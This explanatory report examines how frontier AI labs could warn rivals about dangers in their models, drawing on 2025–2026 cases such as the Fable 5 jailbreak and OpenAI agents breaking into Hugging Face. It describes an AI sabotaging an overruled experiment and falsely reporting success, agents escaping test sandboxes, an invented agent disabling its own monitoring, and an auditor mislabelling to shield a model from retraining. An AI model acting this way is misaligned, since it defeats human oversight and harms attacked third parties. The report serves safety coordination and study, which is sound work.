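# How AI labs could warn each other about danger in a rival's model

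## How one lab can see danger in another's model, and what a warning must do

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for the same customers, but they also use and test each other's products, so one lab sometimes learns that a competitor's model is dangerous before the competitor does. The lab that finds the danger is the reporting lab, and the lab that made the model is the receiving lab. A warning is a message the reporting lab sends about the danger so that someone acts on it.

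The labs have no settled procedure for sending a warning, and specialists regard the gap as serious. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop in which 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored what would most improve AI security. Sharing of information and incidents came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets. The panel was small, and several of the paper's authors sell AI security services.

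### Five ways of finding out

The simplest way to find a problem in a rival's model is to use it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers stress-testing Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive told US officials, and the model was offline by the next evening. Such testing needs no permission beyond a customer account. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), some of them Anthropic employees, put 14 models from six companies through simulated office jobs to look for bad behaviour.

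Labs can also agree to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other access to their models in 2025 to find blind spots in their internal tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Such an agreement helps because the tester already knows whom to contact at the other lab.

A company can also discover the danger by being attacked, which is much worse. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack, so it could not contact the maker and went to law enforcement. OpenAI announced five days after the disclosure that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging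 Face systems, companies say*.

Some makers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own machines. A rival can test such a model for as long as it likes without the maker noticing. The maker can't recall the copies, though, so a warning can alert defenders and help the maker improve the next version, but the current one will stay in circulation.

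The last way is for a lab to find a flaw in its own model and have good reason to think that others share it. This requires no contact with the rival's model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these universal flaws, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same point about failures that carry over between systems. (A "universal jailbreak", by contrast, is usually one that works across many kinds of harmful request, perhaps on a single model.) To warn anyone, the reporting lab has to admit a weakness of its own, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

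### Four kinds of danger

A weakness in safeguards, such as a jailbreak, lets people get around a model's protections. How fast anyone needs to act depends on what the weakness lets people do. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. The warning should go first to the maker's safeguards team, who can often block a known technique, and to their counterparts at any other lab whose model has the same weakness. The public should hear later, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the makers have patched it.

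A capability of concern is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. The term comes from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information. A model can show such an ability without being tricked, since it may simply be better at something than its maker realised. The urgency depends on who already has access to the model. The maker can hold back a model that is still in private testing, but the damage may be permanent if the weights are public. The maker needs to know, but it can only restrict its own model. It can't patch a hospital's software, so a government or the likely targets have a claim to be warned too.

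Misaligned behaviour means that the model pursues an aim of its own against its operator's instructions. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, an AI company's research agent had objected to a training experiment and humans had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as that agent, planted a file of zeros where the real data should have gone, so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. It intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs of that scenario. Ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. An outside lab can't easily judge how urgent such a finding is, because that depends on how much access customers have given the agent. The warning should go to the people who trained the model, because the behaviour didn't come from a bad prompt that could be blocked.

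Finally, an incident may already be under way, in which case warnings need to arrive within hours. They should go first to the victim and to whichever lab can cut the model off. Hugging Face's security team had already begun containment when OpenAI's staff reached it, by OpenAI's own account (2026). Bystanders should be told too. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the same summer, models invented fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute then worked with GitHub to clean up what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

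### An invented case

In this invented case, Lab A and Lab B are competing frontier labs. On a Friday evening, Lab A's engineers are reviewing logs of 200 long tasks they gave to Lab B's newly released agent. In 12 of them, the agent switched off its own monitoring, the record-keeping that lets people see what it is doing, though nobody had asked it to. Lab A knows of no harm to anyone. If Lab A sends a warning, Lab B may dispute the finding, fix the problem, ignore the message, or accuse Lab A of trying to sabotage a launch.

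This is misaligned behaviour, though it could become an incident. If the 6% rate holds outside Lab A's tasks, some of Lab B's customers are probably running unmonitored agents that weekend.

### Three procedures that almost fit

Lab A might look for an existing procedure for sending its message. In its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the FMF distinguishes the three procedures named in the title and complains that people use the terms interchangeably.

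Information sharing is "the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge" among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is usually voluntary, and participants do it in anticipation of risks, before any particular event. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred, which a law or an order generally requires. In incident response, the affected developer's own teams lead a coordinated effort to contain the incident, limit the damage and recover.

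In the table below, the first three columns follow the FMF's comparison, and the last applies the same rows to a warning.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Warning about a rival's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | Real time, once someone has identified an incident | Soon after the finding, perhaps before any harm |
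| Direction | Many-way | One way, usually industry to authority | Depends on context | Competitor to competitor, with a reply needed |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair | Getting one particular model fixed or restricted |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties | Two rivals, sometimes third parties |

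Information sharing comes closest to what Lab A needs. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) assigns near-misses and other worrying signals to voluntary channels, and its members have already exchanged vulnerabilities and jailbreak collections under a sharing agreement, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. But Lab A wants more than collective learning. It wants Lab B to act on one product, this weekend if possible. The agreement's three categories (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) also don't mention misaligned behaviour by name. Lab A would have to file its finding either as a flaw that compromises the model's "intended functionality" or under model autonomy, which the FMF lists as a capability of concern.

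Incident reporting fits worse, because there may have been no qualifying incident, and a legal duty to report would normally fall on Lab B, which doesn't yet know there is anything to report. The FMF's slides of the same title (2026), for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, state that the FMF is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Lab B's staff cannot begin incident response until somebody tells them about the danger.

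The FMF opposes the obvious remedy, which is to merge the procedures so that any message like Lab A's automatically counts as a report to the authorities. It argues that companies will share less if they expect a sharing forum to expose them to reporting duties. The FMF is an industry body and its argument is self-interested, but the incentive is real.

### Six steps from finding to fix

Six things must happen before Lab A's finding does any good: Lab A detects the danger, the finding is checked, it reaches the right person, that person believes it, someone acts on it, and the case is closed.

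Detection can fail without anyone noticing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, point out that probing a model for harmful outputs breaks its developer's usage policies, so a cautious legal department might tell its engineers not to look. Safeguards can also get in the way. When Hugging Face fed its attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, and Hugging Face used a model with open weights instead. In the invented case, Lab A found the problem only because someone was reading the logs of 200 long tasks.

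Checking takes time that Lab A may not feel it has. Twelve in 200 is 6%. A Wilson 95% interval, the formula that Lynch and colleagues use for uncertainty in their rates, puts the underlying rate between about 3.5% and 10%. That range is fairly narrow compared with the 34% to 74% that the same formula gives for Gemini's 11 in 20. Even so, a low rate is hard to reproduce. Suppose that Lab B tries 20 similar tasks over the weekend. If the true rate is 6% and the tasks are independent, Lab B has a 29% chance (0.94 to the power of 20) of seeing nothing, and the two labs could then honestly disagree about whether the problem exists. Lab B would need to run about 50 tasks to push that chance below 5%.

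The interval accounts only for chance error. Lab A's own setup may have caused the shutdowns. The agent may also have behaved differently because it recognised a test. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in an evaluation, and UK AISI lists such awareness as an important limitation of its own testing. If Lab A searched for a setup that produced bad behaviour, its 6% is weak evidence about ordinary use. An AI that reads the logs can also make errors. In one experiment by Lynch and colleagues, an AI auditor was told that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining that removed the tested model's refusals. When the auditor was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, it gave the wrong label in all ten runs.

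Then the message has to reach someone who can use it. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields, and many researchers did not know that the channels existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the labs, and even he and his co-author have needed personal contacts to get findings to the right team. A frontier lab presumably has better contacts than an independent researcher does, but its warning may still go unanswered outside working hours. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, but Lab A's finding isn't a jailbreak, so it may not reach that team.

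A competitor will find it harder to be believed than almost anyone else, because Lab B knows that Lab A gains if Lab B's launch goes badly. Even when both sides accept the facts, they can disagree about how much those facts matter. Anthropic did not deny that Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5, but replied that weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same software vulnerabilities, so the technique gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has since published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks because, it said, developers and governments had no agreed way to describe severity. The framework has no score for an agent that turns off its own monitoring.

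Lab B's safety staff might believe the whole warning and still lose the internal argument over pausing a product days after its launch. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but set their own timelines for fixes and don't promise to act on any particular finding. They also suspect that labs have a legal motive for staying silent, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone suing the company. Lab A's lawyers worry about whether antitrust law lets one competitor urge another to withdraw a product.

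Closure means that Lab B tells Lab A what it changed, somebody reruns the tasks to see whether the change worked, and the other people affected find out. Reports often don't get this far. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Confidentiality terms can also prevent closure. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing a jailbreak without its consent, even after it is resolved, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it unclear whether a participant may tell a second lab with the same vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to contact each affected company separately. If the agents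 of Labs C and D also switch off their monitoring, Lab A may have to repeat the whole process with each lab.

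## Cases where a company found or met danger in another company's AI

There are only a handful of public cases of one company finding or encountering danger in another's AI. The earliest was planned and friendly, but most of the later ones were neither.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other, 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The tests covered only released models, so they did not include GPT-5, which launched in early August.

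OpenAI's findings were mixed, and none of them looks like an emergency. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to catch models making things up, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. OpenAI also tested for scheming, roughly the tendency to deceive people in pursuit of a hidden aim. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it couldn't.

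The comparisons are less reliable than they look, for reasons that would affect any lab testing a rival's model. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes, so a warning based on the raw scores would have been wrong. Another test replayed conversations that human testers had written to break OpenAI's own models. The Claude models did well on it, as OpenAI expected, because the testers had not been looking for Claude's weaknesses. A lab that reuses its in-house tests will probably miss some dangers in a competitor's model for the same reason. OpenAI cautioned against making sweeping claims from these results.

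Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models produced findings closer to what a warning would contain. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had identified several areas where its models could improve, and the areas it discussed included the models' cooperation with people trying to misuse them.

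In its report, published on 27 August 2025, OpenAI already responds to Anthropic's findings, so it had evidently seen them before the public did. That doesn't show that it saw them early enough to do much about them. OODA Loop places the research shortly before a dispute over access that broke out on 29 July, so about four weeks or more passed between the tests and publication. By publication, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. That is quick for research but far too slow for a warning about a model that people are using.

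Few if any changes can be clearly traced to the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched research priorities it already had, and it partly credited one of its own training techniques for GPT-5's better resistance to misuse. It found Anthropic's less familiar scenarios useful, such as those about whistleblowing. It also thought that more standardised testing tools would make a repeat easier, and said the UK and US government institutes could help with that. The pilot shows that two rivals can test each other's models and publish the results without falling out, but it is much weaker evidence that such testing gets dangers fixed.

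### The dispute over access to Claude

The two companies did fall out that summer, over something else. On 29 July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API, the interface through which software uses a model. According to Wired's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5's release, and that this broke its terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

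Wired's sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at coding and creative writing, and to see how it responded to prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. The company receiving such requests sees that they come from a competitor. Some may lead to a safety finding, some will help the competitor build a better product, and many could do both.

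The dispute seems to have done little harm to the safety work. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said OpenAI would keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch the cut-off was unrelated to the joint testing, and it affected a different team, according to OODA Loop's account of the interview. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

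But the permission depended on goodwill. Anthropic's terms, quoted in Crouse (2025), *Claude API Controversy*, forbid customers to reverse engineer Claude or, "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", to use it to build a competing product or train a competing model. A cautious lawyer at a rival lab could not be sure that safety testing falls outside that ban, because what a lab learns about a competitor's safeguards can also improve its own. Usage policies that forbid probing for harmful outputs are a second obstacle. To comply with both rules, a rival needs the maker's consent before it tests the model for problems. Anthropic also seems to have withdrawn access for purely competitive reasons. Crouse notes that earlier in 2025 it had cut off Windsurf, a coding-tool firm, after rumours that OpenAI might buy Windsurf.

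### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

A year later, no agreement was in place when agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an internal research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on them left the test environment to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July.

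Hugging Face detected the intrusion while OpenAI was still unaware of it. Its monitoring uses language models to pick real signals out of the daily noise. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later wrote that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a frontier lab, though that left several possibilities. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes his post.

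OpenAI's technical report gives the following order of contacts:

- 16 July: Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, without knowing whose model was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity inside its own research systems. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face.
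- 20 July: OpenAI's responders find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and get in touch so that Hugging Face can replace them. Hugging Face answers that it has already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server has come up in its own investigation. OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces this publicly.

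The victim therefore learned whose model it was about nine days after the break-in began and four days after the public disclosure. The company responsible made the first contact between the two, worried that it might be a victim itself.

Fox Business reports that four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters the companies did not communicate until 20 July. OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. Reuters' sources may not have counted, or known about, a routine customer enquiry on 17 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days, which is within a day of the delay implied by OpenAI's dates.

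A more important disagreement is over who discovered the problem. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did raise an internal alert on 19 July, but that was three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton told the Black Hat security conference in August that staff had not realised their models had broken out until Hugging Face's disclosure. Staff had already caught and cleaned up after one breakout, but the agents got out again two days later. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

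A private channel to OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face much in the first few days, because Hugging Face did not know whom to call. It could have used a way to ask all the frontier labs at once to check their own logs. Its blog post roughly did this, three days after the attack had stopped. By OpenAI's own account, it first responded to the post by asking about its own data. A broadcast warning only works if recipients consider that the model might be theirs.

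OpenAI afterwards stopped the hacking evaluation and reported that the related workloads were shut down by 23 July. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and said it was centralising its incident response. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders.

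That last step fixed a problem that had hurt Hugging Face during the attack, when commercial models refused to help analyse it. Those models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Anthropic's safeguards had therefore slowed the defence against another lab's model.

Third parties were told later. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a week after its public announcement it was still notifying the owners of affected services. Reuters revealed that one affected company was Modal Labs. Modal's own platform was sound, but the agents had used an unsecured endpoint that one of its customers was running there. OpenAI also disclosed flaws to JFrog, which makes software that the agents had exploited. In this case it could follow normal software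 security practice, in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and helps test the fix.

Competitors had no comparable way to learn what they needed. On 24 July AI executives were publicly demanding that OpenAI explain how the attack had happened (Fortune, 2026), which suggests that they weren't getting enough information in private. Hugging Face's chief executive also wanted the details released for the industry to study, along with $100 million in computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI answered that it would publish a technical report once its review was over. A lab running similar tests that week would have wanted to know at once which precautions had failed. OpenAI had reasons to wait, because it was still investigating and at least one of the flaws needed a fix before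 anyone described it. But it could probably have told a few security teams enough to check their own setups.

### Other cases from 2026

In June 2026, Amazon found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 and privately warned Anthropic. This is the clearest public example from that year of one lab warning another, and no other case led to action so quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that US export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and that Anthropic then restored it with a single filter designed to block one technique for finding software vulnerabilities.

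If one filter was enough, 18 days without the model looks like a large loss, although officials could not have known on the first evening that a filter would be enough. The case is also a poor test of private warnings, because Amazon's chief executive alerted US officials as well. Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, so it might not have withdrawn the model on Amazon's word alone. Other labs could conclude that going to the government gets results, or they could equally decide to keep quiet about minor findings for fear of what a report would set off.

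Two other labs had the same problem at about the same time, through the same supplier. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside companies during tests. Meta reported that one of its models, told to attack a fictitious company, had attacked a real one with the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that both labs traced the problem to Irregular, a contractor that had mistakenly left the models with internet access. It is not clear which lab's problem came first or who told whom. But if either lab or Irregular noticed the error early, a warning to Irregular's other customers might have spared them the same accident. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests and called for shared standards on how to build and secure test environments.

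Xbow, a fourth company, had seen the danger months before. It sells AI agents that look for security holes in clients' systems, with their permission. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Xbow said that its own agents had done similar things in internal testing, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Seven months earlier, staff had forgotten to turn on the guardrails for a lab test, and an agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace. This was much the same kind of failure as the Hugging Face attack, though smaller. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, told his staff to remember that attack as "the first true AI safety incident". A frontier lab that heard about Xbow's test in the winter would have had some reason to recheck its own test environments before July. But Xbow had found the danger in its own agent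 and had no particular company to warn, which may be why such lessons spread slowly.

### The mutual-testing agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile come close to formalising their 2025 experiment in a legally binding agreement, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in the year. Each company would run a series of tests on the other's models for flaws or potential dangers. Each would get API access to models that the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised to keep none of the other's data.

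OpenAI and Anthropic seem never to have signed their agreement to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal reached the contract stage and that the companies then abandoned it for unknown reasons. The article is written for investors and relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, so it is not strong evidence by itself. But The Information's headline also says only that the companies "neared" a deal.

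Ehsan suggests reasons lawyers might have balked. A company that lets a rival probe its model is harmed immediately, because the rival learns where the model fails, while the safety benefit is shared by everyone. The tester could also use the answers to train its own model to imitate the other one, which is called distillation. Ehsan's last reason is the legal risk of having a known danger on record. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar testing scheme, said that the liability "would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival's warning.

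These are guesses about motive, and the reported terms weaken the first two. The deal covered only models that any customer could already query, and it forbade keeping the other side's data, though a lab might not trust its rival to obey. The liability argument still holds, but liability can also encourage fixes, because a company that has a competitor's warning on file and knows a court may read it has a strong reason to take it seriously. The threat of liability could lead to more fixes or to fewer tests, depending on whether a company can avoid receiving the warning. Under a voluntary scheme, it can do so by declining to join. Ehsan concludes that mutual testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary. That may be too strong, since the 2025 pilot was voluntary and both companies finished it. But a one-off pilot whose timing and contents the companies control is a smaller commitment than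 a binding contract.

Even a signed agreement would probably not have prevented the July attack, because the draft did not cover unreleased models and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An agreement might still have helped by giving each company a named person at the other who could take an urgent call.

Cross-testing became more popular after the summer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to deal with safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). According to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said this had been going on for several weeks, which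 would mean it began after the Hugging Face attack. Cooperation on "safety issues" could mean anything from joint research to a shared emergency phone number.

### A shared secret about cryptography, December 2026

In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The danger was in other people's systems, so the companies had to agree on what to tell whom, and in what order, rather than warn each other about a faulty product.

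They told the US government first. In public they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

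This amounts to an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep it secret. Either competitor can break an embargo alone and take credit for the discovery, but this one was easier to keep than most. Each company had made its own finding, so neither had to rely on the other's word. Neither stood to lose customers to the other over the news, and publishing early would have put both companies' own systems at risk along with everyone else's. A lab that finds a fault in a rival's newest model has none of these advantages.

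### How far the companies improvised

| Case | How the other side learned | Time taken | Arranged in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-evaluation, 2025 | Exchange of results, then joint publication | About four weeks or more from tests to publication | Yes, for one exercise |
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | Amazon told Anthropic and US officials | Model offline by the next evening | No known arrangement for involving officials |
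| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Blog post, customer enquiry, matching credentials | About nine days from the start of the break-in | No |
| Cryptography, December 2026 | Separate discoveries, government told first, joint statement | Not known | No known procedure |

In the Hugging Face case, the two companies discovered largely by luck that they were investigating the same attack. The agents had left stolen credentials where OpenAI's responders could find them, and Hugging Face had kept good enough records to recognise them. If the agents had hidden the evidence better, the companies might have kept investigating separately for weeks. OpenAI would also have had less reason to make the connection if Hugging Face had said nothing until it knew more, as many companies do after a break-in.

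Personal and commercial relationships filled some of the gaps. The 2025 tests grew out of cooperation between researchers at the two labs, and OpenAI could approach Hugging Face on 17 July because it was a customer. Large companies with overlapping staff and contracts will often have such a connection. A small company attacked by an unknown agent, or a lab in another country, may have none.

Public cases are a biased sample. If a private warning led the maker to fix the fault and both sides kept quiet, the press would have nothing to report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange vulnerabilities under their agreement, and some of those exchanges may have gone smoothly. We therefore can't tell from the public record how often labs warn each other successfully, but it does show that in July 2026, when an attack was under way and hours mattered, the companies involved had no procedure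 to follow.

Improvisation also gets harder as the number of cases grows. On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation. If one in a thousand warranted a warning to another lab, there would be dozens of warnings to send, and someone would have to work out whom to contact for each.

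## The case for a private channel among the labs

In July 2023 seven companies, including all six of today's FMF members, made voluntary promises to the White House. One was to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum for this, and that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

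The members took much longer to start using the forum than to found it. They signed their agreement to share information in March 2025, 20 months after the promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on all the promises and found that they earned, on average, a little over half of the available points. The scores were based on public disclosures, which can confirm that a company joined a forum but can't show what it told its rivals there.

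### Why keep the channel small and closed

The main argument for a closed channel is that engineers will describe a weakness frankly only if they know who will read the description and what those readers may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum writes in its May 2026 issue brief that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a competitive loss or a lawsuit.

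A small group helps with this. Six companies make 15 pairs, so the safety teams can know their counterparts by name. With thirty companies there would be 435 pairs, and most messages would come from strangers. In a group of six, a company that exaggerates a danger also has to send its next report to the same five companies.

The FMF also argues for keeping the subject matter narrow. If everyone knows in advance which risks the channel is for, each company can send the people who build defences against those risks, and they get information they can use. The FMF warns that under a vague mandate, participants may receive too many messages of little value, or an important message may reach nobody because no one had the job of receiving it. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI, which got only an automated reply, is an example of the second problem.

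In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026 that the FMF had set up its channel before models had their current hacking skills. He argued that strengthening existing trusted channels would be faster and work better than building new institutions, and that these channels should carry a few actionable signals instead of a growing volume of technical detail. He also wanted the government to clarify when information that companies volunteer to an agency might become public. Until it does, companies have a reason to share information with competitors that they would hesitate to share with an official.

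A week later, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 showed what can happen when officials do hear. Amazon had already notified Anthropic when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, which he did that day. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Export controls then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5 without government approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

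Supporters of a private channel can fairly say that two safety teams sharing their findings might have agreed on a filter without taking anything offline. But the teams might also have kept arguing about whether the jailbreak mattered.

### What the agreement says

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The resulting agreement, described in the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, is voluntary and covers three categories of information.

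- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. Examples are jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model fail, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in what a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without authorisation or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, what methods they use, and the technical traces they leave.
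- **Capabilities of concern** include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
| --- | --- |
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection systems, profile attackers and collect signs of a break-in |
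| Safe development of models | Adjust training for safety, for instance with synthetic data that closes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and staged attacks that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Pursue research on responsible development and independent evaluation |
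| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Get better at spotting odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

The last use matters most to a lab that receives a warning, because it clearly allows the lab to repair its own model. The list also protects that lab from the other members. A third member that sees the warning can check its own models for the same fault, but it may not use the information in a sales pitch or to make its own products more capable. Proving that a rival had broken this rule would be hard, because a lab that learns something for safety reasons may be unable to forget it when working on a product.

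The FMF says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public documents don't explain how long a recipient must keep a secret or whether it may pass a warning on to a government or to customers at risk.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories during the first year, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Some of this material is too sensitive to publish because it would help people cause harm. A closed channel has a clear advantage here because it can give safeguards teams a set of working jailbreaks without also giving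 it to attackers.

### Whether it covers a warning about another member's model

As worded, the FMF's description of the agreement covers a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model, because that is a flaw in a frontier model and nothing in the description restricts members to flaws in their own products. When the FMF announced the agreement, Meserole said that "responsible disclosure", the software-security term for telling the maker before the public, was core to its mission.

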